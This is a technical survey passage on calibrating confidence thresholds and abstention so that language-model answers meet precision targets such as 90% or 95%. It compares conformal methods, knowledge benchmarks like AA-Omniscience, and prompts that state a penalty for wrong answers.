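| 8 | 286 | 142 |

Only accepted answers count toward these totals. Someone who doesn't yet know where the threshold will fall has to label answers across the whole range of confidence. If the final threshold accepts a tenth of them, getting 59 accepted answers requires about 590 labels.

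### COIN

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, use this bound to choose thresholds for language models:

1. Set aside a calibration set of questions with known answers, and mark the model's answer to each as right or wrong.
2. Give each answer an uncertainty score. For multiple-choice questions this is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, and for free-form answers it is semantic entropy.
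3. At each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and compute the 95% upper bound on the error rate.
4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target.

With a 10% error target, the choice might look like this:

| Answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 200 | 8 | 4% | 7% |
| 300 | 18 | 6% | 9% |
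| 400 | 36 | 9% | 12% |

COIN would accept 300 answers. The usual R@P90 rule would accept 400, because the observed error rate is still below 10%. COIN accepts fewer answers but guarantees that, for at least 95% of the calibration sets one could have drawn, the true error rate among accepted answers is within the target.

Searching over many thresholds can raise the chance that one passes by luck. To prevent this, COIN's formal rule requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. Taken literally, that rule would accept nothing, because the strictest threshold may accept only one answer, and even if that answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is still 95%. A workable version starts at a threshold that accepts a preset minimum number of answers, loosens it step by step, and stops at the first failure. If the search instead takes the loosest passing threshold anywhere in the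 list, the chance of a false pass can exceed 5%.

The main tests covered five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, and TriviaQA, a quiz with free-form answers. The reported error targets run from 15% to 25%, or 85% to 75% precision. At a 15% target on CommonsenseQA, COIN retained 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, and at 19% it retained all of them. But only about 16.5% of this model's answers were wrong before filtering, so a user with a 19% target could have accepted every answer without a threshold.

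Smaller calibration sets make the bound wider and the threshold stricter. On TriviaQA with a 15% target error rate, using half of the questions for calibration gave an average error rate of 12.6% on the rest, and using a tenth gave 10.2%. The stricter threshold rejected answers that the user could have kept while still meeting the target.

### Methods that control the average error rate

Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, has a weaker guarantee. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a screening procedure that ranks the calibration answers and the new answers together by confidence, then removes them one by one from the bottom. At each step, it counts the wrong calibration answers still in the list, adds one, and scales the total to the size of the new batch. It then divides the result by the number of new answers still in the list to estimate the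 error rate, and stops once the estimate falls to the target or below.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 calibration answers and 1,000 new ones. At some point 400 new answers remain, along with 35 wrong calibration answers. The estimated error rate is about (35 + 1)/400, or 9%, so a user with a 10% target could accept all 400.

The guarantee is that the share of wrong answers stays within the target on average, over repeated draws of calibration and new questions. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the share in any one batch can be much higher. The user also has to fix the target in advance. If a user tries a 5% target, finds that it keeps too few answers and switches to 10%, the guarantee no longer holds. Song and colleagues compute an upper bound on the share of wrong answers that holds at every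 threshold at once with a chosen probability, so the user can look at the results before deciding. They tested it on simulated data and drug screening, not on language models.

In the COIN study, Wang and colleagues report that at the 15% target on CommonsenseQA, COIN retained 36 percentage points more of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B than conformal alignment, a version of conformal selection for language models. Conformal alignment should normally let a user keep more answers than COIN, because its guarantee holds only on average. The scoring probably explains part of COIN's lead. Each method scored zero in any trial where its test error exceeded the target, and a method that meets the target only on average can exceed it in many trials.

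The same scoring may explain why Hoeffding's bound, which is looser, sometimes appeared to beat Clopper–Pearson. A threshold set with Hoeffding's bound can never accept more answers than one set with Clopper–Pearson, but it exceeds the target less often.

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) also controls the average error rate, with a simpler rule. If the error rate is at most $\alpha$, the number of errors minus $\alpha$ times the number of accepted answers is at most zero. LEC requires this difference to be at most −1 on the calibration set and takes the loosest threshold that qualifies. In the table above, it would accept all 400 answers, since 36 − 0.1 × 400 is −4. With no errors, LEC needs 20 accepted answers for a 95% precision target and 10 for a 90% target, compared with 59 and 29 for COIN.

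However, LEC's published guarantee is false. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample. When the answers are ranked by confidence, the first 10% are right, the next 10% wrong, the next 40% right and the last 40% wrong. With 25 calibration answers and a 20% target, LEC's average error rate is 20.8%. The proof fails because it treats the calibration answers as interchangeable with a new answer, but LEC uses the calibration answers to choose the threshold, so the threshold fits them better than it fits a new answer. The ranking is artificial, and on real datasets in the same study, LEC's error rate was never more than about 0.2 percentage points above the 20% target.

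The repair can discard many usable answers. It uses one labelled set to certify a cautious starting threshold and another to loosen that threshold by a limited number of answers. At a 20% error target, the less strict of its two versions kept 77.5% of the answers from Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, while LEC kept nearly all of them with 16.0% wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the repaired method kept 0.4% of the answers and LEC kept 34.7%. Methods with a high-probability guarantee kept more answers than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so accepting a guarantee that holds only on average doesn't always let a method keep more answers.

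*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) offers a guarantee that holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows without bound. Lin and Dong tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage, and MedMCQA, a medical multiple-choice dataset. They set a target error rate of 15% and used about 1,000 calibration answers and 100 random splits. The table averages the results for the two models.

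| Rule | CoQA: answers kept | CoQA: splits over target | MedMCQA: answers kept | MedMCQA: splits over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59% | 64% | 64% | 69% |
| LEC | 50% | 26% | 62% | 19% |
| Lin and Dong | 46% | 13% | 59% | 8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 39% | 3% | 51% | 2% |

The uncorrected rule is the same as for R@P90, but with a target of 85% precision, or at most 15% error. Its average error rates were 16% to 17%. Even a threshold with a true error rate of exactly 15% would show more than 15% error in about half of the splits, because the test answers are a random sample too.

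The order of the rules is plausible, but the sizes of the differences are hard to explain. LEC allows only one error fewer than the uncorrected rule, a difference of 0.2 percentage points if 500 answers are accepted. That shouldn't cut the share of failed splits on CoQA from 64% to 26%. As printed, Lin and Dong's rule would accept nothing at this target unless at least six answers tied for the highest confidence, so they presumably ran a different version.

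### How close the tests come to 90% or 95% precision

The LEC study has the most detailed results at strict targets. Wang and colleagues compared LEC with a Clopper–Pearson rule like COIN's on TriviaQA, using 500 random splits. The table gives the share of each model's correct answers that each rule retained.

| Model | 95% precision: Clopper–Pearson | 95% precision: LEC | 90% precision: Clopper–Pearson | 90% precision: LEC |
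|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 27% | 52% | 60% |
| Vicuna-7B | none | none | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 49% | 83% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 56% | 65% | 89% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62% | 72% | 99.9% | 100% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 67% | 72% | 93% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 75% | 94% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The stronger guarantee cost up to ten percentage points at 95% precision, much less than the differences between models.

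These figures depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. The LEC study accepted any answer whose wording was similar enough to the reference. At a 15% error target, LEC retained every correct answer from Qwen2.5-7B, which implies that roughly 85% or more of the model's answers counted as correct. In the study that repaired LEC, Wang and colleagues required an exact match with a listed answer, and only 45% of the same model's answers to TriviaQA questions passed. The tests may differ in other ways, such as the prompt, but a guarantee of 95% precision by a lenient standard may be of little use to someone who needs exact names for a database.

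Lin and Dong's results are much lower. At a 10% error target, their method kept 28% of all answers on CoQA and 35% on MedMCQA. At a 5% target, it kept 12% on CoQA and 10% on MedMCQA, and found no usable threshold in 16% and 22% of the splits, respectively.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, covering question answering, classification, finding names in text and extracting data into a fixed format. Three kinds of bound yielded a valid threshold in only 7% to 11% of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target (5% to 20%). At a 10% target, almost all of these successes were in data extraction, where the average error was about 3%.

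High error rates explain much of this. On TriviaQA, 44% of answers were wrong on average, so even a perfect ranking could have kept only 62% of all answers at 90% precision. On NQ Open, another question-answering dataset, 80% were wrong, and the limit was 22%. The search procedure may also have contributed, because it started from the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 answers and stopped at the first failure. The simplest of the three bounds can't support a 10% error target with fewer than 150 accepted answers, even if all of them are right. A search that used this bound and started with 20 answers would therefore have stopped at once, even if a looser threshold would have passed.

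### When new questions differ from the calibration questions

All these guarantees require the calibration and new questions to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any result. Random draws from a single pool meet this condition. Thresholds set on Wikidata's filled entries failed for several relations because the empty entries are not exchangeable with the filled ones.

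The condition covers the model's settings as well as the questions. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and the source of questions the same and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the parameters. Temperature controls how strongly a model's probabilities favor the most likely option. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, halving the temperature changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. The first option would then pass a threshold of 0.9, although it is no more likely to be correct than before.

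A related guarantee has the model return a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. On a hard multiple-choice dataset, eight small models met this target when they were calibrated and used with the same settings: their sets included the right option 90.2% of the time on average. When the settings differed, this fell to 64% on average and 51% in the worst case. On other datasets, the same kinds of change did little harm or made the sets too cautious, so no standard correction would work. One safe option is to calibrate separately for every setting and use the most cautious threshold, but that makes the sets larger.

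Changing the questions can do more damage. Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example from TriviaQA to NQ Open. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 such tests. A method that adjusts the threshold using feedback on which accepted answers were wrong also failed in 14 of the 16, at every adjustment speed tried. Before any filtering, the average error in these tests was between 40% and 84%, so meeting the target would have required rejecting at least a third of the answers.

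Kotte also proves that no method can guarantee a target under arbitrary change if it receives labels only for the answers it accepts, because it must accept some answers before it can detect that they are now mostly wrong. A monitor that also received labels for rejected answers stayed within the target in all 16 tests. Someone adding facts to a database would therefore need people to check some of the rejected answers too, at least until the threshold had been shown to work on the new questions.

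Unlabelled answers alone aren't enough to guarantee precision. Two collections could have the same questions, model answers and confidence scores, but with accepted answers that are all true in one and all false in the other. A method that uses only the answers and scores must choose the same threshold for both, so it can't guarantee precision in both.

Unlabelled answers can help estimate precision in a new collection under a further assumption, for example that answers with the same score are equally likely to be right in the old and new collections. Suppose 95% of high-scoring answers and 70% of medium-scoring ones are right in the calibration set. If accepted answers in the new collection are half high-scoring and half medium-scoring, their expected precision is 82.5%. Some versions of conformal selection use this kind of reweighting. But the assumption would probably fail for a Wikidata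 relation such as "owned by", because some subjects without a recorded owner have no owner.

### One guarantee for many relations

A guarantee for a mixed collection doesn't extend to each relation in it. For example, raters accepted about 90% of GPT-3's new Wikidata statements overall, but only 24% of those about owners.

The same thing can happen within a ranking. When the repaired version of LEC loosened its starting threshold for Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, 23.4% of the added answers were wrong, above the 20% target. Across all accepted answers, the error rate was still only 7.8%.

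A user who needs a guarantee for each relation has to calibrate each one separately. For the 22 relations in the GPT-3 comparison, a 95% precision target requires at least 59 accepted answers per relation, or 1,298 in all, even if none are wrong. If each guarantee may fail with 5% probability, about one of the 22 could be expected to fail. For all 22 guarantees to hold together with 95% probability, each relation needs a stricter bound, which raises the minimum to 119 accepted answers per relation.

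The human checks of new Wikidata statements used about 50 answers per relation, which is too few to support a claim of 95% precision even if every answer is correct. Fifty answers can support a claim of 90% precision if at most one is wrong. Of the 16 relations in the GPT-3 check, only official language meets the 90% standard, and none of the seven in the BERT check does.

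## Tests of current models that let them decline to answer

In COIN and similar methods, a program outside the language model decides which answers to keep. Current models can also withhold answers themselves by replying that they don't know. The main tests of factual knowledge allow this reply and report how often a model is right, is wrong or declines to answer, but not its recall at fixed precision. Liu and colleagues measured recall at 90% precision for Gemini 3 Pro and o3-pro on blank table cells, but newer models have replaced both. It is unclear whether anyone has done the same for the leading closed models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

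### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, with 4,326 short factual questions that each have one right answer. A grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions that uses the same scoring method.

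That score rewards guessing. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, the harmonic mean is $2C/(N+A)$. Answering one more question raises it, on average, if the answer's chance of being right exceeds $C/(N+A)$, half the current score. A model with a score of 40% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, while declining to answer scores zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*,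 the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. This is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 2,370 of 3,000 questions right, gets 360 wrong and declines 270. Its hallucination rate is 360/630, or 57%, and its precision is 86.8%. If it then answered 30 of the declined questions, all correctly, its precision would rise to 87.0%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, to 60%. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate 5%, so those 30 correct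 answers would slightly lower the model's Index.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate and poor precision. On the original test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. If it got 1% of the questions right, it would also get about 1% wrong, so about half of its answers would be errors.

### One pair of numbers per model

A model's accuracy and either its net score or its hallucination rate are enough to calculate how many of its answers were wrong, and so the precision of the answers it chose to give. For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, the highest of any model, so it answered 12% of the questions incorrectly. The figures for the two earlier Fable models come from Artificial Analysis (2026). For Gemini 3 Pro, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave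 a hallucination rate of 88% and later listed an accuracy of 56%.

These sources don't give Gemini 4 Carbon's exact accuracy, but Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that its hallucination rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. This lower bound on its accuracy is enough to set limits on the other figures.

| Model | Developer and date | Test version | Right | Wrong | Precision |
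|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, November 2025 | 1 | 56% | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September 2026 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, November 2026 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, November 2026 | 1.1 | 45% or more | 2.3% or less | 95% or more |

These precision figures leave out partial answers. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, but its right and wrong answers total only 91%, so about 2.4% were presumably partial. Counting them as errors would lower its precision from 74% to 72%. If Gemini 4 Carbon gave the same share of partial answers, counting them as errors could lower its precision to about 90%. The Fable results also include some answers from other Anthropic models, which take over when a safety filter flags a question. Artificial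 Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9% of the questions for Fable 5.

Each row of the table shows how many answers the model chose to give and how many of them were right, which is only one combination of precision and recall. Calculating R@P90 requires a ranking of the answers, so that a user can set the cutoff at any level. Without that ranking, it's impossible to tell whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon would supply more facts at 90% precision.

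Gemini 4 Carbon already meets the target of 90% precision, so its recall at that precision is at least 45%. Recall could be higher if it also gave some of the answers it withheld. Fable 5.2 gives about 91 answers per 100 questions, of which 79 are right, so a user would have to discard some to reach 90% precision. If its confidence were higher for every correct answer than for any error, the user could discard only errors and recall would be 79%. If its least confident answers were right half the time, the user would have to discard about seven of the 91, and recall would be 75%. If its confidence were the same for errors as for correct answers, no threshold would reach 90% precision, and recall would be zero.

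Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions, half of them about knowledge, and prompts models for a confidence score with every answer. It publishes only the share of correct answers. Ranking the answers by stated confidence would take little work and give a first estimate of R@P90 for every model tested, although Kim and Kang found that stated confidence is a crude way to rank answers.

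### Stating a confidence target in the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because most tests reward it. If "I don't know" scores the same zero as a wrong answer, guessing can only help. They propose that each question include a confidence target *t*, the penalty for an error, and an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident. A correct answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero, and an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

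| Confidence target | Cost of an error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 75% | 3 points |
| 90% | 9 points |
| 95% | 19 points |

The penalty makes answering worthwhile only above the target. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. With a 90% target ($t = 0.9$), an answer that is 80% likely to be right ($p = 0.8$) has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline.

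AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for a 50% precision target. With that penalty, giving an answer that has a 60% chance of being right raises the expected score. Raising the penalty to nine points, for a 90% target, reverses the order of the two newest models in the table. Fable 5.2, with 79% of questions answered correctly and 12% answered wrongly, falls from 67 to about −29 (79 − 9 × 12), while Gemini 4 Carbon scores at least 24. A score below zero with this penalty means that the model's precision is below 90%. The comparison puts Fable 5.2 at a disadvantage, because it might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated a nine-point penalty.

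Like any minimum probability for each answer, this rule can give a user far fewer answers than a 90% precision target for the whole set would. An answer that is 75% likely to be right has an expected score of −1.5 under the nine-point penalty, so the model should decline even if more than 90% of the accepted answers would still be right with it included.

Unlike R@P90, the rule also depends on calibration, because the model must itself estimate accurately whether an answer is 85% or 95% likely to be right.

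### Whether models follow written payoffs

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt can make a model decline the questions it would get wrong. Their prompt asked for a confidence score and stated a payoff of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". It also listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When a model declined, the researchers asked again and required a best guess, to see whether the withheld answer was wrong.

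The questions came from PopQA, which includes many about little-known entities. The table gives the share of questions answered, then the precision of those answers. The last column covers the answers with the highest confidence stated by the model, limited to the number answered under the full prompt.

| Model | Plain question | Told it may say "I don't know" | Full prompt | Ranked by stated confidence |
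|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 46.7% | 29%, 78.0% | 56%, 64.5% | 56%, 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 55.6% | 70%, 67.5% | 71%, 67.8% | 71%, 67.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 31.7% | 0.2%, 87.9% | 45%, 48.5% | 45%, 42.9% |

With those payoffs, answering beats declining only when $p-(1-p)>0.4$, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, which means *p* must be above 70%. A model that estimated *p* accurately and maximised its score would therefore have at least 70% precision. None of the three models reached that under the full prompt, and Llama fell more than 20 points short. They overestimated *p*, or they didn't apply the payoffs consistently.

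When models were simply told they could say "I don't know", Gemini still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama answered almost none. The same instruction therefore can't serve as a common threshold for different models.

Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improved abstention by 28.7% over ranking by stated confidence. They measure abstention as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The 28.7% is an average of a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5 mini, a user would have done better to collect all the answers and then set a threshold on stated confidence.

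Their most informative test of Kalai and colleagues' proposal changed the number of points at stake and left out the written principles. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini. It still answered 69% of the questions, and 42.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 41.8% before. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above 99.4%.

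The reward for declining mattered more. When Zong and colleagues offered 40 points for "I don't know" and one point for a correct answer, the share of wrong answers fell to 28.5%. Declining every question would have earned the highest score, but the rates in the study imply that the model still answered about 43% of them.

A model that perfectly maximised its score would make the same decisions under a penalty for wrong answers as under an equivalent reward for declining. Adding nine points to every outcome and dividing by ten changes the scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and declining from +1, −9 and 0 to +1, 0 and +0.9, but leaves the best decision on every question the same. GPT-5 mini's behaviour suggests that a 90% target might work better as a reward for declining. However, the test covered one small model and announced only the payoffs, whereas Kalai and colleagues would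 also state the target in words. Their proposal is also meant to change what developers train models to do, and a model trained on such scores might respond to a penalty that GPT-5 mini ignores.

### Making a claim less specific

When a model has low confidence in a detail, it can make the claim vaguer instead of dropping it. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split a long answer into single claims and asked the model for its confidence in each. If confidence was below a chosen threshold, the model wrote a series of vaguer versions, and the program kept the most specific one that met the threshold. For example, if confidence in Amelia Earhart's exact birthday was too low, the answer could give only the month or the year. The program dropped a claim only if no version met the threshold, then rewrote the answer from the remaining claims.

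The tests covered five models and two sets of questions with long answers, and compared the method with seven others, including one that removes every doubtful claim. The method reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, by up to 35.61% compared with that one.

Coverage in this study is the share of the original information that the rewritten text retains. A claim counts for more if it narrows down the possibilities more, so a full date of birth counts for more than a birth year alone. Without this weighting, a model could reach almost any precision target by being vague. R@P90 counts accepted answers equally, so the results can't be compared directly with it.

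The method would help with only some gaps in a knowledge base. Wikidata can store a year when nobody knows the exact date, and a country can be a useful substitute for a city. But a video game's developer has no useful vaguer version, since an editor couldn't enter "a software company" as an entity. Automatic scoring may also count a vaguer answer as an error, as it did in Knowledge Vault when a triple was more general than the one in Freebase.

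### Higher accuracy or more usable knowledge

Average accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience test rose from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 in ten months. Precision over all the questions these models answered also rose, from 59% to 74%, but remained far below 90%.

Some of the newer models' gains in correct answers don't help a user with a strict precision target. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got about 1.8 more right than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong. Its additional answers were right about half the time, and its net score didn't change. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 similarly scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points.

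Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. For a model with 60% accuracy, that fall in the hallucination rate alone would raise precision from 62% to 75%.

Gemini 4 Carbon's results are the best evidence that models now have more knowledge that is usable at high precision. It answered at least 45% of a hard set of questions correctly with very few errors, and a user could accept all its answers without setting a confidence threshold. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro got more than a third of all questions wrong on an older test. The newer test is harder for most models, so easier questions probably don't explain the improvement.

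Gemini 3 Pro may also have given many reliable answers, mixed in with its guesses. With a good enough confidence score, a user could have kept its answers to up to 62% of all questions at 90% precision (0.56/0.9). Some of Gemini 4 Carbon's improvement may therefore come from better detecting when its answers would be wrong, rather than from storing more facts. This still helps someone filling a database, because correct answers are of little use if they can't be told apart from wrong ones.

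Size seems to affect accuracy more than the ability to decline. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on its test was closely correlated with model size, and took Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy as a sign that it might be much larger than its competitors. The hallucination rate doesn't follow this pattern. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on version 1.1, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. The small model probably declines most questions because it knows few of the answers. With a hallucination rate of 8%, it would need an accuracy of about 42% to reach 90% precision.

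This counts against Veseli and colleagues' suggestion that models larger than davinci may not improve at fixed precision. It isn't decisive, because the questions are different from theirs and Google hasn't published Gemini 4 Carbon's size, so the gain could come from training rather than size. For the Claude models, the evidence shows higher accuracy but not how much of it a user could keep at 90% precision.

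These scores also don't show how well the newest models would do on Wikidata's obscure subjects. AA-Omniscience draws its questions from academic and industry sources, which cover their topics far better than any source covers a minor footballer or a village school. PopQA's questions are closer to the obscure kind. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were still wrong on about a third of the PopQA questions they answered.
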